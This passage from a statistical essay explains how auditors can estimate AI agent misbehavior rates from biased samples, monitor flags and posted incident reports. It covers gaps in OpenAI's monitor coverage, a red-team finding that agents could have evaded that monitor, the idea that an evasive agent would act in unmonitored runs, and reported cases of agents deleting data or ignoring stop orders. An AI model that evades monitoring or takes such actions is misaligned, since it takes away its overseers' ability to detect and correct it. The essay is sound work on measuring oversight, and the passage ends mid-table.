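Suppose an auditor has 1 million transcripts out of 1 billion, the true rate is 0.1%, and the correlation is 0.001. Then √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is 31.6 and *σ* is 0.0316. Their product is about 1, so the error is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, and the rate in the sample is 0.2%, double the true rate.

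Meng also calculates the size of a simple random sample that would have the same typical error. Apart from a small correction, this effective sample size is

*f* / ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²).

In the example, the effective sample size is about 1,000, so the million transcripts estimate the rate only about as accurately as a random sample of 1,000 would. Such a sample would contain one bad transcript on average, and often none or two, so its typical error would be 0.1 percentage points.

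The usual effective sample size, which Pinterest uses, ignores any remaining selection bias, as the review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out. By that measure, an unweighted sample of a million would have an effective size of a million, however badly the selection had distorted it.

Even a correlation of 0.001 matters when the behavior is rare. In the example, it means that bad transcripts were twice as likely as good ones to enter the sample (*k* = 2). A correlation of −0.001 would mean that the selection had removed every bad transcript, so the observed rate would be zero. In a random draw from a billion transcripts, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.00003.

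If *k* stays at 2 while the auditor collects more transcripts, the estimate remains at 0.2% and the conventional margin shrinks around it:

| Transcripts in the sample | Conventional 95% margin, in points | Distance from the truth, in standard errors | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.088 | 2.2 | 840 |
| 100,000 | 0.028 | 7 | 980 |
| 1 million | 0.009 | 22 | 1,000 |
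| 10 million | 0.003 | 71 | 1,000 |

Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of the 2024 US presidential election, derives a similar result for close races. If the sampled fraction and the correlation stay constant, the distance in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size.

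Meng's example is the 2016 election. He guessed that all the polls together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Data from a large election survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Trump and reporting it to a pollster. With that correlation, the 2.3 million responses are about as informative as 400 random ones, and the margin of error is 5 points instead of 0.06. In an even race, that correlation corresponds to a *k* of only 0.9. The same amount of selection matters less when the answer doesn't have to be as precise. For a behavior with a true rate of 0.1%, a *k* of 0.9 would give an observed rate of 0.09%, and few auditors would worry about that difference.

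The correlation can't be calculated from the sample alone, because *R* is 1 for everything in it. Meng suggests borrowing a value from a similar study in which the truth later became known, as happens after every election. For transcripts, borrowing *k* is usually easier. The correlation depends on the sampled fraction and the prevalence as well as on the selection, so a value from a study that sampled 1% of the population would be misleading for one that sampled 0.001%. In the table above, *k* is 2 in every row, but the correlation rises from 0.0001 to 0.003.

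A sample that covers a very large fraction of the population deserves more trust. Meng asks whether to prefer a 1% random survey with a 60% response rate or a self-reported administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population. The correlation between being included and the value being measured could be up to 26 times as strong in the large dataset as in the survey before the large dataset became the worse choice. For transcripts, an archive that holds 80% of all runs can overstate the rate of bad runs by at most a quarter of the true rate, even if it includes every bad one. It can still understate the rate badly, because the missing 20% may contain most or all of the bad runs.

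### The vaccine surveys

Meng's identity usually can't be used to calculate the error because nobody knows the true rate. Bradley and colleagues could calculate the error in US vaccine surveys because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. The last column of the table allows for a 5% error in the CDC's own figure.

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | Range |
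|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | 14 to 20 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points | 11 to 17 |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points | 1 to 7 |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Delphi–Facebook intervals were too narrow to see on the chart and far from the CDC's figure. In April, that survey's effective sample size was less than 10. A random sample of 10 people has a standard error of almost 16 points when half of the population has had the vaccine, but it would often be at least as accurate as the Delphi–Facebook survey.

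The surveys differed in whom they could reach. Delphi–Facebook sampled active Facebook users. The Census Bureau invited only households whose email address or cell phone number it had, about 81% of those on its address list. Ipsos recruited its panel by mail from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had no internet at home. These people made up only about 1% of the final sample, so they can't account for much of Ipsos's better performance by themselves.

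Weighting didn't correct the large surveys. Delphi–Facebook weighted by age and gender but not by education or race, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 points. The Census Bureau did weight by education and race, but its survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship contributed, since it correlates with both vaccination and answering surveys.

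The errors grew over the spring, and so did the correlations for the two large surveys, but the selection didn't necessarily get worse. *Big data, big problems*, the reply to an early version of the study, notes that a correlation can rise without any change in the sampling mechanism. Suppose *k* stayed at 2.2, meaning that vaccinated people were always 2.2 times as likely as others to respond. The survey would be about 3 points too high when 3% of adults had the vaccine and about 17 points too high when 60% did. That is close to the pattern that Bradley and colleagues found.

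Vaccination surveys in India and Germany had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India with the official count between May and September 2021. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated uptake by an average of 37 percentage points, while the smaller, with a median of 2,700, overestimated it by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* examined 34 estimates of vaccination among people aged 18 to 59 in Germany. Twenty-nine differed significantly from the benchmark, and the median error was 9.8 percentage points.

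The German results also show the risk of borrowing a correction from an earlier study. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 underestimated the vaccination rate, but most of the significant errors across all 34 surveys were overestimates. Adjusting the later surveys upward because of the earlier ones would have made most of them less accurate.

### Weighting toward known totals

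Analysts usually weight a selected sample to match the population. If the company publishes how many runs used tools and how many only produced text, the auditor can calculate the rate of bad runs in each group and combine the rates in the population's proportions. More elaborate methods fit a model that predicts the behavior from a transcript's features, or estimate each transcript's inclusion probability and weight by its inverse. Small errors in the estimated probabilities can greatly distort the result. If a run's inclusion probability is estimated at 1 in 1,000 but is really 1 in 100, the run gets ten times too much weight.

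All of these methods assume that within each group, or among transcripts with the same features, bad and good ones were equally likely to reach the auditor. In other words, *k* is 1 once the auditor has taken the features into account. If this is true, weighting removes the bias. If not, weighting can make the estimate worse. Suppose bad runs are twice as likely as good ones to enter the sample in both groups, and tool-using runs are underrepresented:

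| Type of run | Share of population | Share of sample | True rate | Rate in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using | 10% | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Text-only | 90% | 95% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The true overall rate is 0.95%. The unweighted sample gives 1.4%, and weighting it to the correct share of tool-using runs gives 1.85%. Weighting increases the error because it corrects only the shortage of tool-using runs, which had partly offset the surplus of bad runs.

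The auditor couldn't detect this from the sample, because a true rate of 1.0% with *k* = 1 and a true rate of 0.5% with *k* = 2 would both produce an observed rate of 1.0% among text-only transcripts. Dominitz and Manski show that without any knowledge of the missing cases, weighting does not narrow the worst-case bounds. Knowing the groups helps only if the auditor also knows something about the missing transcripts in each group, for example that text-only runs can't delete files.

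Kawano and colleagues, who treated 68,371 rated responses as the traffic of a deployed system, also tested a newer remedy called prediction-powered inference. An AI judge scores every response in the population, people label a sample, and the analyst adjusts the judge's average by the average difference between the human labels and the judge's scores in that sample. With a random sample, this adjustment removes the judge's systematic errors. When Kawano and colleagues drew ratings at random within each type of conversation, the 95% intervals of the methods they compared contained the true averages 94% to 96% of the time. But prediction-powered inference can't correct the misleading intervals from the biased sample, because the judge's errors there differ from its errors in the population.

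The judge's scores couldn't replace the missing information either. Users rated the responses they chose 81.7 out of 100 on average and the others 54.1, a gap of about 28 points. The gap in the judge's scores was only about 5 points, so they barely reflected the feature that drove the selection. An auditor who had recorded which responses users chose could have removed the bias completely by weighting on that, since nothing else affected the draw. In a real audit, however, the auditor isn't told which features affected the selection.

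The same weights also have to serve every behavior in the audit, although selection may favor some behaviors and hide others. *You Get What You Sample* (Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino, 2026) gives an example from web security, where researchers often estimate how common a flaw is by testing sites from Tranco, a list of popular websites. The paper compared 500,000 sites on this list with 24.8 million hosts in Common Crawl, a much broader archive. Random samples from the list gave excellent estimates for the list itself but underestimated the prevalence of the measured flaws on the broader web by about 30%, and larger samples didn't help. The table gives the rates for each flaw and the *k* that would produce the difference if the list were a sample of the archive.

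| Type of flaw | Popular sites | Broad archive | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content type | 0.44% | 16.43% | 0.02 |
| Encrypted connections (HSTS) | 14.55% | 27.02% | 0.46 |
| Clickjacking | 9.69% | 18.48% | 0.47 |
| Cookie security | 23.27% | 31.28% | 0.67 |
| Injection | 23.99% | 14.69% | 1.8 |
| Cross-site access (CORS) | 0.58% | 0.28% | 2.1 |

Two of the flaws were more common on popular sites, a reversal that the 30% average doesn't show. If a researcher had used the *k* for clickjacking to correct the figure for injection, the estimate would have gone from 24% to 40%, when the archive's rate was under 15%. An auditor who measures *k* for deleted files and applies it to leaked passwords could make the same mistake. The archive doesn't contain the whole web, so the true values of *k* may be different.

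### The case for nonprobability samples

Some survey researchers think this kind of criticism is too demanding. *Big data, big problems* accepts that large surveys don't solve every problem but argues that the vaccine study judged them on a task they were poorly suited to. It estimates the Facebook survey's effective sample size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week when the task is deciding how to distribute resources among regions. The reply also objects that Meng's framework, when applied to surveys, leaves out errors other than sampling bias, such as people misunderstanding a question.

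The data of Bradley and colleagues give the regional argument some support, but how much depends on the date. In March 2021, the survey's ranking of states by vaccination rate had a correlation of only 0.31 with the CDC's ranking. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, although the survey's national estimate was getting worse. An auditor might likewise be able to rank products by failure rate from a sample that badly overstates all the rates, provided that *k* is similar across products. The auditor would still have to check the ranking separately, and a successful check wouldn't guarantee that later rankings were accurate.

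A more basic defense is that probability samples of people hardly exist anymore. When fewer than 2% of the voters a pollster calls respond, the pollster has to assume, like the operator of an opt-in panel, that respondents resemble everyone else. This is a strong argument about surveys, and it applies to studies that ask users to donate their chats. It is weaker for stored logs, because sampling them doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to take part. An auditor with access to a log database can draw a random sample from it, and needs assumptions only about runs that never entered the database or were deleted.

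Researchers agree more about combining probability and nonprobability samples. *Bayesian predictive inference when integrating a non-probability sample and a probability sample* (2023) recommends using the nonprobability sample as a supplement and calls relying on it alone risky. Meng adds that when analysts combine data sources, they should give small, high-quality ones far more weight than their size suggests.

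Suppose the auditor with the million biased transcripts also obtains 3,000 random ones. If the auditor weighted the two samples by size, the random sample would get 0.3% of the weight and the estimate would stay at about 0.2%. If the auditor knew that the biased sample was about as useful for estimating the rate as 1,000 random transcripts, the random sample would get 75% of the weight, and the typical error would fall to 0.050 percentage points, from 0.058 for the random sample alone. This gain is small, and it requires a good idea of how biased the million transcripts are. But the biased sample contains about 2,000 bad transcripts and the random one about three, so an auditor who wants to know what the failures look like would have to study the biased sample.

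## Auditing from transcripts that a monitor flagged

Companies that run AI agents often have a monitor, usually another AI model, read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones for people to review. Auditors may receive only the flagged transcripts. These are a heavily selected sample, but auditors can measure how selective the monitor was if the company kept the unflagged transcripts and shares them.

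### Precision and recall

Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts and flags 2,000, of which 400 are bad. Its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are bad, is 400/2,000, or 20%. Its recall is the share of all bad transcripts that it flagged. The auditor can't calculate recall from the flagged transcripts alone, because they don't include the bad ones that the monitor missed. The flagged transcripts would be the same whether the monitor missed 100 bad transcripts, which would make recall 80%, or 3,600, which would make it 10%.

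A monitor with high precision can still have low recall, since a developer can usually raise precision by having the monitor flag only the most blatant cases. Suppose the million transcripts contain 1,000 bad ones, and the developer raises the threshold until the monitor flags just 100 transcripts, 90 of them bad. Precision rises from 20% to 90%, while recall falls from 40% to 9%. Confirmed cases drop from 400 to 90, and someone who sees only the flagged transcripts could mistake that drop for better behavior by the agent.

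The signal a monitor uses also affects which failures it finds. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI judges search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, and then assess whether the model had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models' behavior. If they made up a tenth of all conversations, they would contain only about 18% of the violations. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the judge noticed because the user complained about losing data. If the user had not discovered the loss, the search would not have flagged the conversation. The method suits Sheahan's purpose of discovering unknown kinds of failure, but it can't show how common they are.

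Developers often measure precision on a test set with an unusually large share of bad cases, as Sheahan did to compare judges. Precision is lower in ordinary traffic, where bad cases are rarer. A judge that catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of good ones has a precision of 95% if 30% of the test set is bad. In traffic where 0.1% is bad, its precision is 4%, because there are so many more good transcripts to flag by mistake.

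### The elusion test

Lawyers face a similar problem when software sorts millions of documents into those that may be relevant to a lawsuit and those that probably aren't. To check how much the software missed, they read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones. This is called an elusion test, and the share of discarded documents that are relevant is called the elusion rate.

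In the example above, the monitor left 998,000 transcripts unflagged. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 of them at random and finds nothing bad. By the rule of three, the elusion rate could still be as high as 0.1%, so the monitor may have missed up to about 1,000 bad transcripts. Recall may therefore be as low as 400/(400 + 1,000), or 29%.

Each transcript in the sample stands for about 333 unflagged ones, so a single bad one changes the estimate a great deal:

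| Bad ones among the 3,000 | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall | Upper limit on number missed | Lower limit on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1,000 | 29% |
| 1 | 333 | 55% | 1,580 | 20% |
| 2 | 665 | 38% | 2,090 | 16% |
| 5 | 1,660 | 19% | 3,500 | 10% |

The limits are one-sided, at 95% confidence. Finding one bad transcript cuts the estimated recall almost in half but lowers the limit only from 29% to 20%. An auditor who finds none should report the limit, because the estimate of 100% is not credible. If the only bad transcript is a borderline case, a second person should read it, because the decision changes the estimated number of missed cases by 333.

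Showing that recall is high takes much more reading. To set a lower limit of 50% on recall, the auditor would need to read about 7,500 unflagged transcripts and find no bad ones. A limit of 80% takes about 30,000, and 90% takes about 65,000. If the monitor scores every transcript, the auditor can avoid some of this reading by sampling more heavily just below the threshold and weighting the results, as described earlier.

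A low elusion rate can be misleading on its own. If just under 1,000 of the million transcripts were bad, less than 0.1% of unflagged transcripts would be bad even with the monitor switched off. The auditor should convert the elusion rate into recall, or at least report it next to the prevalence.

The test also requires that the unflagged transcripts still exist. Under the retention rules described earlier, an auditor who arrives in the third month may find only the flagged ones. The auditor could then measure the monitor's precision, but not its recall unless the company had set aside a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

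### Correcting an AI reader's mistakes

Few auditors can read 30,000 transcripts by hand, so many will ask an AI model to do it and then correct for its mistakes. Let *p* be the true prevalence, *r* the AI reader's recall, and *α* (alpha) its false-positive rate, the share of good transcripts that it labels bad. The share of all transcripts that it labels bad is then

*a* = *r* × *p* + *α* × (1 − *p*).

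Solving for the prevalence gives

*p* = (*a* − *α*) / (*r* − *α*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose the AI labels 3% of a random sample bad, and in earlier tests it had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The corrected prevalence is (3% − 2%)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 1.1%.

The estimated prevalence depends heavily on the false-positive rate. It would be 0.6% if that rate were 2.5%, and 1.7% if the rate were 1.5%. Someone would have to check about 3,000 good transcripts by hand to narrow the rate to that range, and about 75,000 to get within a tenth of a percentage point. If the assumed false-positive rate is higher than the share of transcripts that the AI labels bad, the formula gives a negative prevalence.

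Crayton (2026) ran into this problem in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, which compares two prompts. Six models answered questions about nonexistent cities, films and scientists, then received either a neutral follow-up asking them to reconsider or a confident one insisting that the thing was real. An automatic scorer found unsupported claims in 39.7% of answers to the neutral follow-up and 51.0% of answers to the confident one, a difference of 11.3 percentage points. A separate AI model, used as the reference, put the difference at 7.0 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction moved the estimate in the right direction, to 3.2 points, but it relied on error rates from only 48 checked answers per prompt. The resulting 95% range, from −14.6 to 19.7, made the estimate too uncertain to use.

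Prediction-powered inference, the method that Kawano and colleagues tested, avoids estimating error rates separately. It corrects the AI's average using a random subset that people have read:

estimate = AI's rate in all transcripts + (human rate − AI's rate) in the subset.

Suppose the auditor reads 5,000 random transcripts out of a million and finds 55 bad ones, or 1.1%. The next table shows what happens with two different AI readers.

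| | Reader with many false alarms | Reader with few |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled bad among all transcripts | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| False alarms in the subset | 100 | 5 |
| Missed in the subset | 5 | 10 |
| Correction, in points | −1.9 | +0.1 |
| Corrected estimate | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 95% margin, in points | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The 5,000 human labels alone would give a margin of 0.29 points. Adding the second AI reader's labels cuts that roughly in half, but adding the first's makes the estimate worse than using the human labels alone. A refinement called power tuning gives the AI's labels less weight when they agree poorly with the human ones.

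If the auditor took the AI's error rates from the same 5,000 transcripts, the Rogan–Gladen formula would also give 1.1%. The two methods can give different answers when the error rates come from somewhere else, such as the developer's test set. The formula then assumes that the AI has the same error rates in both places, while prediction-powered inference measures the AI's bias in the population being audited. To measure that bias, the auditor must read a random subset of the population, or one drawn with known probabilities. An auditor who read only the transcripts that the AI labeled bad would find its false alarms but none of its misses.

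Both methods treat the human labels as correct. The auditor can keep those labels independent of the AI's by mixing flagged and unflagged transcripts and hiding the flags, since people may look harder for misbehavior when they know that a monitor flagged the transcript.

### Errors that a check can overlook

Crayton also found that the automatic scorer's measured precision depended on how the check sample was drawn. One sample deliberately included many difficult answers, such as ambiguous ones that the scorer's rules couldn't settle. The other, a representative sample, took equal numbers from each model and prompt. For answers to the neutral follow-up, precision was 0.667 in a set of 81 difficult answers and 0.958 (23 out of 24) in the representative sample. For another prompt, the figures were 0.633 and 0.966.

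The scorer was the same in both samples, and neither figure is wrong. A sample of difficult cases helps show how a scorer fails, but it understates how often the scorer is right in general. The representative figure is rough, since 23 out of 24 is compatible with a true precision anywhere from 80% to 99%. It also describes an equal mix of six models rather than the traffic of any real product. The reference labels came from an AI model, so if that model and the scorer made the same mistake, it would count as a correct answer.

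A scorer with good overall accuracy can still produce a false difference between two groups. In the representative sample, the scorer agreed with the reference on 92% of the answers, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the six prompts. With so few answers per prompt, chance could explain that spread. A larger test on 300 matched cases gave clearer evidence. A follow-up expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels, and that smaller rise could have been chance. An auditor who compares two agents should therefore check the monitor's labels separately for each agent.

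Even a monitor with almost no false alarms can bias a result through the cases it misses. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, had a language model label 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not, then compared salaries. Fewer than 1% of the non-remote postings got the wrong label, and most of these apparent false alarms really were remote according to their text, so a precision check would have found nothing wrong. But the model missed 55% of the remote jobs, which made remote work appear to pay about 9% more when the corrected figure was about 15%.

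The misses caused so much bias because they weren't random. The model caught remote jobs when a short posting mentioned remote work at the top, but tended to miss them when a long posting mentioned it once, and the long postings were for better-paid jobs. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared. Removing the misses eliminated the bias, while removing the false alarms left it unchanged. This result comes from one dataset, and Farahat shows that false alarms cause most of the bias when a rare trait is labeled with purely random errors.

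A monitor of agents could fail in a similar way if it catches misbehavior in short sessions but overlooks a single bad step in a long one. Suppose it flags 450 bad runs that each caused $100 of damage and misses 550 that each caused $300. The average loss is $100 among the flagged runs but $210 across all bad runs. The auditor would find this error only by reading unflagged transcripts, and should read more of them where misses are likely, such as in long sessions.

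False alarms can also become more common deeper in a conversation. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared AI labels with crowd workers' labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrongly labeled 12% of harmless comments toxic when they didn't contain the word "you", and 51% when they used it or a similar word at least four times. For a single crowd worker, the rates were 6% and 10%. People address each other more often deep in a thread, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply when measured by Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points when measured by the crowd's.

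The textbook correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, made this worse, raising the false increase to 2.02 points per level. The formula subtracts the same false-positive rate at every depth, so it can't remove an error that grows with depth. It then divides by *r* − *α*, which is less than 1, and this makes the remaining trend steeper, including the false part. Yue recommends having people label comments drawn with known probabilities and using those labels to correct the AI's. About a thousand human labels were enough to rule out the trend in Haiku's labels.

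Haiku didn't show the same bias in conversations between people and chatbots, so an auditor of chat logs shouldn't assume that "you" causes false alarms there. But other features could cause false alarms. If a monitor reacts to error messages, for example, it may report that agents behave worse as their sessions get longer, because long sessions contain more error messages.

### How much of the traffic developers monitor

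The elusion test doesn't cover transcripts that the monitor never received, and these may matter a great deal even if they are a small share of traffic. In March 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding-agent traffic and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups.

Suppose OpenAI's agents make a million runs, 1,000 of them unmonitored, and the monitor finds all 10 cases of some rare behavior in the monitored runs, a rate of 0.001%. If 1% of the unmonitored runs also show the behavior, that is another 10 cases, so half of all cases occur in a thousandth of the traffic. It is very unlikely that all 1,000 unmonitored runs show the behavior, but custom setups may well differ from standard ones in what the agent can access and who supervises it. An agent trying to avoid the monitor would also have a reason to act in unmonitored runs. OpenAI reported in March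 that it had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming, but even one case in the unmonitored traffic would mean that such behavior had occurred undetected.

Outsiders later arrived at lower figures. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in July and August by two researchers, one from the nonprofit METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, who had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), the two researchers estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. For internal agents running on Codex, the figure was 99.2%.

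However, the monitor skipped events in which an agent condensed its memory to make room for more work, which left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unread from May to July. The monitor therefore read about 89% of all Codex traffic (90% of the 99.2% that was eligible) and missed roughly 11%, over a hundred times the share that OpenAI had given in March. The two figures cover different months and may count traffic differently, so the March figure may still have been right. OpenAI's staff had already noticed the gap and fixed it during the exercise. Outside researchers have also found several ways agents could have evaded the monitor, and OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards.

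OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) acknowledged that the company had not monitored all training and use of models with tools. OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involve tools, for all models at least as capable as its model Sol. For the stronger model Astra, it required monitoring of all use with tools. OpenAI's September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described "universal monitoring of full trajectories", including the models' written reasoning, for internal use of Astra and similar models.

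By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose layers are, in order, probes that examine a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the transcript, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and people. In the August description, the first layer passed only potential concerns to the next, so an auditor who receives cases from the last layer sees only what every earlier layer passed on. OpenAI says it also evaluates the system through audits of current internal traffic. Such an audit can measure recall if it includes a random sample of the transcripts that the first layer did not flag.

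Developers publish less about what their monitors miss. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about monitoring their agents after the fact, and that outsiders couldn't judge from this how effective the monitoring was overall. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial transcripts of attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts reach a human reviewer. If a monitor flags 90% of the attacks, later filters keep 60% of those, and reviewers recognize 80% of what they receive, the whole system catches about 43%. That figure would apply to real misbehavior only if the artificial attacks resembled it.

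OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases, because a monitor could catch all of those and still miss most subtle cases. GovAI recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, how many test attacks reach human reviewers, and how many of those the reviewers escalate.

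High coverage can't make up for poor detection, or the reverse. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators test separately whether monitors cover all internal uses of a model and whether they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. To combine the two, the auditor multiplies the monitor's recall on the transcripts it received by the share of *bad* transcripts it received, not by its share of all traffic. In the example of a million runs, the monitor received 99.9% of the traffic but only 10 of the 20 bad runs. If it had flagged 9 of those 10, its recall would be 90% on the traffic it read but 45% for the company as a whole.

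## Reading incident databases and publicly shared transcripts

Some transcripts reach an auditor only because somebody chose to publish them. A programmer posts a screenshot of an agent deleting a folder, a user shares a public link to a strange chat, or a newspaper reports a case and an editor adds it to an incident database. Researchers can collect this material without a company's permission, and it includes some of the best-known evidence of AI misbehavior. But nobody has a list of the runs that users didn't post.

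### The factors behind a count

The number of incidents that researchers know about in a given month is a product of five factors:

known incidents = use × true rate × chance of being noticed × chance of being posted × chance of being found.

Suppose agents make 10 million runs in a month and 0.1% of them go wrong, which makes 10,000 bad runs. Users notice half of these and post 2% of the ones they notice, which makes 100 posts. If the researchers' search finds 60% of the posts, they count 60 incidents. The average inclusion probability of a bad run is therefore 0.6%, the product of the rates of noticing, posting and finding.

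A rise in the count can come from any of the five factors, and small increases compound because the factors multiply. If each grew by about 37%, the count would rise 4.9-fold, although agents would misbehave only about 37% more often.

The chance that an incident is noticed depends partly on the agent. In many publicly reported cases, the agent admitted what it had done when the user confronted it, so an agent that confesses will probably appear in more reports than one that keeps denying it. The chance that an incident is posted depends on employers' confidentiality rules and on whether such stories are getting attention that week, and the chance that researchers find it depends on their search terms and software.

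### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience study

The most detailed count of this kind comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Misaligned goals are those that differ from what the AI's developers or users intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behavior, which may be only covert or only misaligned, as when an agent openly ignores an order to stop.

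They collected posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, carried an image or a link to a chat, and contained either a word suggesting misbehavior, such as "lie" or "delete", or an expression of alarm. Two language models then filtered the posts:

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts kept by a cheap first model | 183,420 | 5.4% |
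| Posts scoring at least 5 out of 9 | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

The first model had instructions to keep borderline posts. The second, Claude Opus 4.6, read the post and any screenshots, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error if scheming was uncertain.

| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Irrelevant, an ordinary error, or a claim without evidence | Not counted |
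| 3–4 | Some evidence, but innocent explanations remain plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, minor or of doubtful credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of behavior limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a skeptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious scheming | 0 |

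The score combines the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behavior. If users start posting clearer screenshots, more posts will reach the threshold of 5 even if the agents behave as before. About three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold to 6 would have left 182 incidents. The researchers told the model in its prompt that scores of 7 to 9 should be a reliable indicator of trends, but only 30 incidents scored that high, too few to measure a trend over five months with any precision.

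### Checking the scores and merging duplicates

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and nine language models rated the same posts three times each. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa between the two experts was 0.70. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, with a kappa of 0.77.

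This doesn't show that the model was a better judge than the experts. Each expert was compared with a single rating, while the model was compared with a consensus that was mostly an average of two ratings and therefore less noisy. Picking the best of nine models on the same 52 posts also makes the winner look slightly better than it is.

A bigger problem is that the researchers chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behavior and posts that showed none, so the set can't show how many of the 895 credible reports were false alarms. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in 400 of the irrelevant posts, about 450 of the 895 would be false alarms. Experts could have estimated the number by rating a random 200 of the 895. An elusion test on the low-scoring posts would have shown roughly how many real incidents the model missed.

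Several posts often describe the same event, so software grouped posts with similar summaries. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts were at least slightly alike. The largest group held 112 posts about an agent that deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta. Merging those posts accounts for over half of the drop from 895 posts to 698 groups.

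The software could also merge separate events, so the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts. They called this a "manual review" but listed Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it. The review split six posts about Claude deleting data into six incidents, for instance, because they described different events. It also split five posts about the coding tool Replit into five incidents, but by the study's own descriptions, two of those posts were about the deletion of the same production database and two others were about the wiping of the same codebase. The database, which held more than 1,200 executives' records, appears to be the one whose deletion *Fortune* reported in July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the monthly figures date incidents by when people posted about them, which may be long after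 the event.

### Whether the comparison series control for reporting

The count rose from 65 incidents in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32, or 4.9-fold. Statistical tests rule out ordinary day-to-day variation as the cause. To test whether people were simply talking more about the subject, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the rise with two other series from X:

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days | Growth |
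|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The comparison rules out any explanation that would have raised all three series by the same factor, such as more people using X, greater general interest in AI, or a data collection fault that lost posts at random in the early months. If researchers retrieve posts long after they were written, some will have disappeared, which makes the earliest month look quieter than it was. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) dates the start of monitoring to November, so the researchers may have retrieved some of the October posts later. The comparison corrects for the missing posts as long as incident reports disappear at the same rate as other posts.

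It can't correct for a change in who is posting. Suppose the posts that passed the first filter came from two groups. People who run AI agents have screenshots of what went wrong, and 5% of their posts describe a new, credible incident. Everyone else mostly comments, jokes or complains, and only 0.05% of their posts describe one.

| | First 32 days | Last 32 days |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by people who run agents | 1,000 | 5,900 |
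| Other posts | 30,159 | 47,549 |
| All posts | 31,159 | 53,449 |
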